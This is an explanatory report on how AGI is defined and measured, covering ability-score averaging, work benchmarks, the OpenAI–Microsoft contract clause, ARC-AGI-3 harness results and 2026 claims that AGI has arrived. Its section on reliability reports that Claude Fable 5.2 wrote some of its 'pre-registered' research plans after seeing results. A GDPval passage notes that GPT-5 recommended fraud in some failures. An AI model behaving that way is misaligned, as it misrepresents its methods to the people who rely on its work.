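The published scores cover only these two models, and newer models have since overtaken both. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, analysed the slightly later Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but used their results on 17 other benchmarks, so his figures cannot be added to the table. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, partly because models still made up facts and could not keep learning.

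### What an average can conceal

A system with full marks on nine of the ten abilities and none on long-term memory storage would score 90%. It would start every working day with no memory of its colleagues, its mistakes or its unfinished project, even though its score sounds close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves, compare the condition to amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

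Using the geometric mean instead would reveal the problem. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero would lower the forgetful system's score from 90% to 0%.

Fourati builds on this idea. He argues that the ordinary average wrongly lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another, and replaces it with a family of averages:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

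The s's are the ten scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and when p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's own measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
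|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 24 |

(Fourati gives GPT-5's average as 58, one point above the total in the table of abilities.)

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. It comes out at 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works. If he had made that number a thousand times smaller, the result would have been 8. The same change would lower his overall measure by only about one point.

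The geometric mean reflects the loss of an essential ability, which the ordinary average understates, but it can greatly overstate a trivial gain when a score is near zero. If the forgetful system scored just 1% for memory, its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 63%, although it would still forget almost everything.

It also treats every ability on the list as essential. A person born deaf might get almost no points for auditory processing, and a zero there would make the whole score zero, yet deaf people have general intelligence. Fourati's argument works for long-term memory, because so much work depends on it, but not for hearing. In support of his measure, he notes that GPT-5's score of 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. That is weak evidence, since there is no reason for percentages on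 two unrelated scales to agree.

No formula for combining the scores can settle which abilities a general intelligence must have, but readers can at least use the separate scores to judge that for themselves.

### All the capabilities of the human mind

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the brain's cognitive capabilities, so a system with no long-term memory would not qualify, however well it did at everything else.

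One of the capabilities he has in mind is scientific invention. He has suggested testing for it by giving a system only the knowledge that Einstein had and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

The test addresses Chollet's worry that builders can give a machine skill by training it on enough data, because the answer would not be in the data. A system that passed would have gone far beyond what it had learned. But the test would be hard to run. The builders would have to keep all later physics out of the training data and make do with far less text than a modern model learns from. The testers, who know the answer, would also have to avoid revealing it in their questions.

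Failing the test would show much less than passing it. Almost every physicist alive in 1915 had access to roughly the same knowledge as Einstein and did not discover general relativity, but nobody thinks they lacked general intelligence. Passing would not be enough to show general intelligence either, since a system might discover the theory and still be unable to follow a conversation among four people. The test is best understood as a check for one rare ability that ordinary benchmarks miss.

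In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a framework that could make the wider standard measurable. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) write that a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have would be a historic milestone, which is very close to Hassabis's wording. They divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

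Testers would give an AI system a range of tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so developers couldn't train on them. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the system beats in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues do not add the ten results together, so a missing ability stays visible.

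They presented the framework with profiles of hypothetical systems and did not rate any real ones. They found large gaps in the tests available for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, though good tests already exist for some other faculties.

### Which human?

These definitions compare machines with very different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the skill in question. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, whether or not they have the skill. To reach the 50th percentile, a system would need to know as much law as a typical lawyer in the first comparison, but in the second only as much as a typical adult who has finished school.

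Few people with a degree would match the well-educated adult that Hendrycks and colleagues use as their standard. They explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything they test, from calculus to judging music. They also acknowledge that their examples are in English and assume a particular culture.

Even "better than the median person" is ambiguous when there are ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten matches at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system may not match half of the people in all ten at once. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, but even with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the share would be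 only about 9%. Most people would therefore be better at something than a system exactly at the median in every faculty.

The ambiguity nearly disappears at the top of the scale. If a system is at the 99th percentile in each of ten faculties, at most 1% of people can beat it in each one, so at most 10% can beat it in at least one.

Hassabis's phrase leaves even more room for interpretation. No single person has all the capabilities of the human mind at a high level. If AGI must equal the best human at each one, it would nearly be what Morris and colleagues call superintelligence. If it only has to do everything that ordinary people can do, the standard is far lower. His choice of Einstein suggests he means a level near that of the best humans, at least in science.

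The choice of which human to compare a machine with depends on the purpose of the comparison, so no choice is neutral. A school leaver is a reasonable standard for asking whether a machine has the abilities that people share. To find out whether it could speed up the search for a vaccine, one would have to compare it with virologists.

### Does the body count?

Most of these definitions leave out physical skill. Morris and colleagues think physical skill makes a system more general but do not require it. They note that the critic Gary Marcus disagrees, since his proposed tests include working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

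Hendrycks and colleagues aim to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors", but the theory they start from also covers physical abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their ten abilities with a standard list of 16 from CHC research and finds that they dropped six physical or sensory domains, including smell, touch and movement. Their test still does not separate mind from body very cleanly, because a system earns points for the sound of its voice, its reaction time and how quickly it can draw circles with a mouse.

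*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but reaches nearly the opposite result, because it gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability. A system with full marks in every cognitive domain and zero for sensory and motor ability would score 0.5. So CHC theory doesn't determine whether a definition should include physical abilities. Burnell and colleagues take a middle position, including control of a body or robot as part of generation but leaving touch and smell for a later version. They say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

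Leaving out physical skill makes sense if the aim is to study thinking. The omission matters more when somebody claims that AGI would protect humanity. A system with a perfect score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition might design a vaccine, but people or robots would still have to make, test and deliver it.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities occur together in fairly predictable ways. Somebody who cannot supply the missing letter in "do_r" probably cannot read. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, GPT-4 got no points for letters and words but full marks for writing. It processed text in chunks and had trouble identifying the letters inside them. A letter test that works as a measure of literacy in people would therefore have been badly misleading for GPT-4.

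Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is meant to. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests may lack it when applied to computers. The problem also affects the list of abilities. Researchers derived the CHC groupings by using factor analysis to study differences between people, and the strengths and weaknesses of machines built in other ways may group differently.

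Memory is the hardest case. Hendrycks and colleagues score working memory and long-term storage separately, as human tests do. They observe that developers make up for poor storage by giving a model an enormous amount of text at the start of each task, and for unreliable recall by letting it search for facts. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say the workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. But Burnell and colleagues think the human division between short-term and long-term memory may not apply to machines. They would measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism.

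The disagreement is partly about facts. Hendrycks and colleagues say that rereading is inefficient and fails on work that takes days or weeks. If a system with good notes could carry on a six-month project as well as a person, it would be hard to argue that it lacked a necessary ability. If it kept losing track, Burnell and colleagues' tests should detect that too.

Tools raise the same difficulty. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including anything built into it, because that is what people will actually use. They admit that this is a little like deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they picked up a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. At a minimum, they want the people in the comparison to have the same tools. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't show what either side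 could do without them.

Both kinds of test are worth running. Testing a system with its tools helps people decide whether to rely on it, and testing its abilities one at a time helps explain its failures. It is still uncertain how much a weakness in any one faculty would matter at work. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social cognition to struggle with complicated dealings between people, but they say researchers have yet to demonstrate these links. They advise anyone who deploys a system to also test it on the job itself.

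## What counts as AGI when it is defined by work or money?

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by work rather than mental abilities, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system with no long-term memory could therefore qualify if it did the work. This definition ought to be easier to test than one about the mind, because employers already judge and price work. A tester still has to decide which work counts, how much of it is "most", what a system must do to outperform people, and how much help it can have.

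### What the Charter's wording leaves open

Suppose, with invented numbers, that digital work earns 45% of all wages, and that a system beats people at 90% of digital work but can do no physical work. If all work counts, the system covers about 40% of it by value (0.45 × 0.9), which is less than half, so it is not AGI. If only digital work counts, the same system covers 90% and is AGI. Even if it beat people at all digital work, it would cover only 45% of all work, so it still would not be AGI by the first measure.

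The Charter does not exclude physical work, but it is easy to misread it that way. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. The word "cognitive" lets the invented system pass, and "as well as" lets a system qualify by matching people rather than outperforming them. METR's working definition also leaves out physical work, but it is stricter because it requires AI that can do nearly all other work as well as an expert, including complicated projects lasting months.

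Wages are an awkward measure of value because machines can change them. If the invented system did its share of the work so cheaply that the price of that work halved, that share would fall from about 40% of the total to about 25%. The system would then seem further from AGI, even though it had not gotten any worse. Wages also leave out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

A tester could avoid the shifting prices by fixing the list of work, and its value, at a certain date. But a fixed list would leave out the new work people move on to when machines take over the old. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced human calculators but could not do the jobs they moved on to. They think AI may be different, because a system that could do all of today's remote work, without special preparation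 for the test, would probably have general skills that let it learn new jobs as they appeared. If so, success on a fixed list would be good evidence of a wider ability, though the Charter doesn't require one.

"Outperform" could mean doing better work, or doing acceptable work faster or more cheaply, and the comparison could be with an average worker or a leading expert. Morris and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy above zero, and the Charter doesn't specify how autonomous a system must be to count as "highly autonomous". The meanings of "outperform" and "highly autonomous" also depend on each other, as OpenAI's own attempt to measure economically valuable work shows.

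### Tests made from paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. These are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each of the nine sectors that individually contribute more than 5% of US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or engineering drawing.

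Other professionals in the same occupation score a system by comparing its work with the human expert's without being told which is which, although a model's style can reveal it. The original trial compared seven models on a subset of 220 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons as of October 2025. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

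A result like this does not translate directly into the Charter's terms. A later model that won 60% of its comparisons might be slightly better than the experts at every kind of task, and so outperform them at all the work in the test, or it might win every time on 60% of the tasks and lose every time on the rest. An average also counts a catastrophic failure the same as any other loss. When graders looked again at the tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost to the human, they judged about 3% of its failures catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Because of such failures, an employer might turn down a system with a better average than its staff.

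Speed is even harder to interpret, because it depends on whether someone has to check the model's work. GPT-5 finished its tasks about 90 times faster than the experts. But experts needed 109 minutes on average to review its work on a task, compared with 404 minutes to do the task themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that if an expert reviews everything and redoes whatever isn't good enough, using GPT-5 is only 1.12 times as fast as working without it.

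Mazeika and colleagues tested whether AI could do whole jobs of the kind sold online. Their Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and a few took more than 100. Each AI system received the original brief and files and had to deliver the finished work. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equal to what the freelancer had produced.

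In October 2025 the best of six systems, an agent called Manus, completed only 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators rejected an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, floor plans that did not match the client's sketches, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one to the next. Some files would not open. The systems did best at editing audio, making images such as logos, writing reports and coding simple charts.

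A system's score on the index also depends on whether "most" means most projects or most dollars. Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, which is half its score when counting projects.

### Why the results are so far apart

GPT-5 took both tests. It beat the human expert in 39% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects.

Part of the explanation is that a whole project has more chances to fail than a single task. If a project has ten steps and any uncorrected mistake makes the result unusable, a system that gets each step right 70% of the time will succeed on only about 3% of such projects. GDPval provides some evidence for this, since the models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer.

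The kind of work also matters. Mazeika and colleagues say that GDPval concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, which current AI does relatively well. Their own index includes far more design, audio and video work, where a system has to look at or listen to what it has made to notice mistakes. They conclude that high GDPval scores show that AI could help people with their work, but that only a test of complete projects can show whether it could replace them.

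The Remote Labor Index is a better test of the autonomy in the Charter's definition, but GDPval is a better sample of the economy, since few people earn their living from freelance animation. Neither covers physical work or jobs that depend on dealing with other people. Both also provide a complete brief, although working out what needs doing is a large part of many jobs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had difficulty working out the missing context. A system could get full marks on both tests and still not outperform people at most economically valuable work.

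By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting results for its Astra model on newer tests of work. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a process with several steps. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, compared Astra with the Charter's definition and judged that it had moved further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model.

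These tasks are much harder than exam questions, and the improvement on OSWorld is substantial. However, the scores can't be compared with those from GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, because the tasks and the marking are different. They also can't show whether AI systems "outperform" people unless people attempt the same tasks. A score of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam would be impressive if office workers completed 50% of it, but poor if they completed 95%.

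### The clause in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI and Microsoft had money at stake in the definition of AGI for almost seven years. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI planned to cover its computing costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Their contract, which became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

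The contract kept the Charter's definition but usefully corrected it by requiring a single system that could do all the work. The Charter refers to "systems", so a hundred narrow programs, each better than people at one occupation, might qualify together.

Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms covered only technology that came before AGI. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. The exclusion fit the nonprofit's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, because it kept a single company from controlling the most powerful technology. But it also meant that the board could end a major investor's rights by declaring that OpenAI had attained AGI. Microsoft worried that OpenAI would do so too early, according to Fortune.

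The companies seem to have dealt with this worry by adding a financial condition. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under that agreement, OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI and Microsoft did not announce this figure.

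The threshold makes sense as protection for investors, because OpenAI could not use AGI as a reason to cut Microsoft off until it had systems that could generate enough profit to pay Microsoft in full. It is a very poor definition of AGI. A company can earn $100 billion by selling phones or advertising, and a lab that built AGI and gave it away would earn nothing. The threshold is also harder to check than it looks, because it concerned the ability to generate profits, which somebody would have had to forecast.

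METR lists another economic definition, from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in which AGI would mean the world economy growing by 10% a year. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy, so AGI could exist long before it produced that much growth.

### From a panel to a calendar

New terms that OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published on 28 October took the final decision away from OpenAI by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by the company. The companies did not explain in the announcement who would choose the experts or what criteria the panel would apply. In a joint statement the following February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they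 again did not give the definition.

Two months later the companies rewrote the agreement. The terms that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April do not mention AGI.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI; lasts through 2032 and includes models built after AGI | Not exclusive; lasts through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No mention |
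| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Cloud services that can sell access to OpenAI's models | Only Microsoft's Azure, until AGI | Any |

Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and the technology site The Verge concluded the same. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed this in September at the press briefing where he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack that appears in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

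A contract can work even if it contains a vague term. Lawyers often write "reasonable" into agreements, and courts manage to apply it. The Remote Labor Index relies on the same word, and its evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time about what a reasonable client would accept, though Mazeika and colleagues expect less agreement as AI systems produce more complex work. Disagreement is a bigger problem for "AGI". Everyone could agree that OpenAI's 2019 models fell short of it, but the system that triggered the clause would have been a borderline one, and people disagree about those.

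By then the two sides would also have had strong reasons to disagree. Under the October terms, once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights. If the panel had been asked about the hypothetical system that does 90% of digital work and no physical work, its decision could have depended entirely on whether "economically valuable work" included plumbing. AI experts have no special authority on that question, so the companies would have needed to settle it in the contract. Nothing they published suggests that they had.

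Using dates avoids the argument over what counts as AGI, but it also gives up the clause's original purpose, which was to keep the most powerful systems under the nonprofit's control. In 2019, Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI. It now runs through 2032, however capable OpenAI's models become.

The Charter's promise to assist a rival that comes close to AGI first still depends on the disputed definition of AGI. OpenAI could use fixed dates for its obligations to Microsoft, but a date wouldn't work for this promise, which depends on what a rival is close to building.

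## Has AGI already arrived?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would say AGI began "about this time", possibly with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Business Standard noted that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials. Brockman was more direct in an interview quoted in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls Astra "proto-AGI" and compares it to the first smartphone, which started an era without having every feature of today's phones.

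Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems on which OpenAI had trained Astra, Free Press Journal reported. Nvidia sells those systems, and Huang had already said in March, six months before Astra's release, that AGI had effectively arrived.

OpenAI's announcement highlighted a test result from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the successors to Chollet's puzzles. ARC Prize considers Astra a step change in what AI can do, but writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

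AGI Society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test. Nobody can check their claims as they stand, but Astra and its successors can be compared with other people's written definitions.

On November 22, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived, two days after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's Claude. Musk offered no specific evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and critic of such claims, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*.

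### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, make a plan, and change it when something unexpected happens. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games do not require language or specialist knowledge, so a player cannot win by remembering facts.

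ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. The test measures the number of actions as well as success because a machine that finds the answer after thousands of random moves has not learned the game efficiently. This follows Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, which also underlies ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

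### Why Astra has two scores

A model plays these games through a harness, the software that shows it the game, stores its notes and passes on its moves. ARC Prize ran Astra in two different harnesses.

In the Standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it wrote down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record gets too long. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra could do before each move.

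| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Remembering its earlier thoughts helped Astra far more than thinking harder. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the Standard run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs were 3.66 times as fast.

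OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to the loss of reasoning between moves. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

Both sides have a point, because the two scores measure different things. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other models run in the same harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, still an eightfold gain in two months.

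The 99.9% figure better measures whether an AI system can learn these games as well as people do. The people in the trial could remember their earlier thoughts, and they would surely have done worse if they had forgotten them after every move. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where the model has to select what to write down. That is a useful skill, but it would be odd to deny that a system is generally intelligent just because it performs badly without its memory.

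Neither score can settle whether Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

The best models have since come close to solving the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat the lower of those scores, with 81.2% in the Standard harness. Most models score far lower. ARC Prize's *Results* lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10% and an open model from Meta at less than 1%. So if AGI has arrived, only a handful of systems have reached it.

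### The case that current systems are already general

In February 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence. They said general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a human way of thinking. This is persuasive when applied to people, since a historian who cannot do calculus or speak Portuguese still has general intelligence. It therefore seems unfair to disqualify a machine for having gaps.

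The argument has become stronger since then. Mollick gave Fable 5.2 a series of unrelated jobs:

- It turned a small USB keyboard into a games console, apparently without any public instructions to follow, by reading the code of the apps that control it. It then wrote six games for it.
- It screened 22 business ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan.
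- It rebuilt a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a piece on each of 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors.
- It chose a research question about the cost of registering a company, found the data and wrote a paper. When Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, the paper estimates, registrations rose by about 17%, without a comparable rise in later business activity.

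A system that can do all of this is not narrow in any ordinary sense. The usual objection used to be that such systems only repeat patterns from their training data and would fail on anything new. ARC-AGI-3 was designed to detect that failure. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and now accepts that this is no longer true of Astra on this test.

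The most impressive evidence comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was one of the subject's most famous unsolved problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks. Their proof ran to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day, but conventional peer review is still far from complete. Other researchers have since produced a version of about 76,000 lines.

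### The case that they are not

Some familiar objections to calling the best systems AGI no longer apply. These systems can solve unfamiliar puzzles and do advanced mathematics, and Mollick says their weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors and made-up facts. The remaining objections are about whether they can learn on the job, work reliably, perform evenly across tasks and come up with original ideas.

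**Continual learning.** A new employee gets better at a job over months, but GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. The best systems can now partly make up for this by keeping notes. In a robotics test that the company Artificial Analysis released in November, each model had five practice runs at every task and could save instructions for itself. ARC Prize found that Astra, when it could run code, wrote small software libraries for particular games and kept notes as it went. These methods carry lessons through a game or from practice to a test, but they do not show that a system could become a better accountant from six months of experience, and ARC-AGI-3 is not designed to test that. The objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, but it has not been answered.

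**Reliability over long tasks.** Mollick stopped the business experiment before learning whether Fable could run the company, because he worried that it would charge customers for something poor. Its plan also relied on some infrastructure that did not exist yet. Fable answered every criticism of its research paper with a new analysis and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages. Mollick had told it to register its methods in advance, but it kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. Its first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless. Fable could fix such problems in minutes once Mollick described them, but it had not found them on its own.

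Other users report the same pattern. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is extremely poor at identifying what the user wanted. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with".

Independent tests of the original Astra were also less favorable than OpenAI's. It scored the same as its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's overall index and did worse at customer service and at reasoning about large documents, according to Live Science. OpenAI's internal tests put its rate of made-up answers at 4.2%, down from 12.2%. Artificial Analysis also found a large improvement, but from 92% to 51%. The tests must have been very different to produce such different rates, so an employer can't use either result to predict how often Astra would mislead staff.

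**Uneven abilities.** The robotics test put nine language models in charge of a simulated humanoid robot. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that all nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse and GPT-6.2 Astra could play a toy piano, but no model got a single item into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed only five dishes in the rack, though a child can do both chores.

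Some of the failures have causes other than a lack of intelligence. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five attempts out of ten, then succeeded every time after researchers changed only the control software. Specialised systems are also further ahead. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Most definitions of AGI do not require physical skill, so LeCun's point about driving is a better answer to Musk than to Brockman.

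**Original scientific ideas.** After the Riemann proof, it is hard to argue that AI cannot contribute to original mathematics, though it is unclear from the proof whether Alpöge or Claude had the decisive ideas. VentureBeat judges that people still decide what to work on and supply the initial strategies. For example, the physicist Nathaniel Craig worked with Astra on a way to define the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points. Craig suggested the strategy and Astra led the detailed proof. He called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

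A November preprint proposing a quantum theory of gravity is the closest anyone has come to passing Hassabis's Einstein test. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist who also works at OpenAI, wrote it with heavy use of Astra. Other physicists dispute the theory, and nobody has verified it. Even if it is right, Astra had a physicist's help and was presumably trained on a century of physics that Einstein did not have.

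Fable's paper on company registration is a modest counterexample, because the system chose the question. But choosing a good question in a field with established methods is much easier than inventing a new theory. ARC Prize's next benchmark, planned for early 2027, is meant to test tasks that require new ideas.

Observers also risk crediting one system with the work of several. In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. As AGI Society notes, the proposed proof came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra, so it is evidence of what OpenAI can build rather than of what Astra can do.

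### How each definition judges the best systems

The table checks the best systems of November 2026, mainly GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, against the leading definitions of AGI. Where those two have no results, it uses the latest earlier model that does. The verdicts are judgements, because most of the definitions lack a finished test.

| Definition | Verdict | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
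| Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments, weighted by simplicity | None possible | Success in many kinds of task | A pass mark, agreed weights and a total that someone can calculate |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people | Not yet | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels | Open-ended and physical skills |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI: matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Plausibly yes, if "most" means more than half | Good work in coding, business planning, literature and research | An agreed list of tasks; knowing when its own work is poor |
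| Morris and colleagues, Exceptional AGI: 99th percentile on most cognitive tasks | No | Top-level mathematics | The same level in most other fields |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% on ten mental abilities | Probably not | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, and newer models are much better | Proof of lasting memory and accurate recall |
| Hassabis: all the brain's cognitive capabilities | No | Contributions to major proofs | Independent scientific invention; lasting memory |
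| OpenAI's Charter: autonomous and better than people at most valuable work | Not shown | Astra scored 59.3% on office tasks and 41.4% on automating processes | Human scores on the same tasks; physical work; less supervision |
| METR: does nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert | No | Months of human work in hours, on some projects | Reliability on complicated projects that last months |
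| Mollick: as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Almost | His own trials of Fable 5.2 | Taste, judgement and noticing its own mistakes |

OpenAI built GDPval to test how well models do valuable work, but it reported no GDPval result for Astra, as EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026. Astra ranked well below its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's own version of the test.

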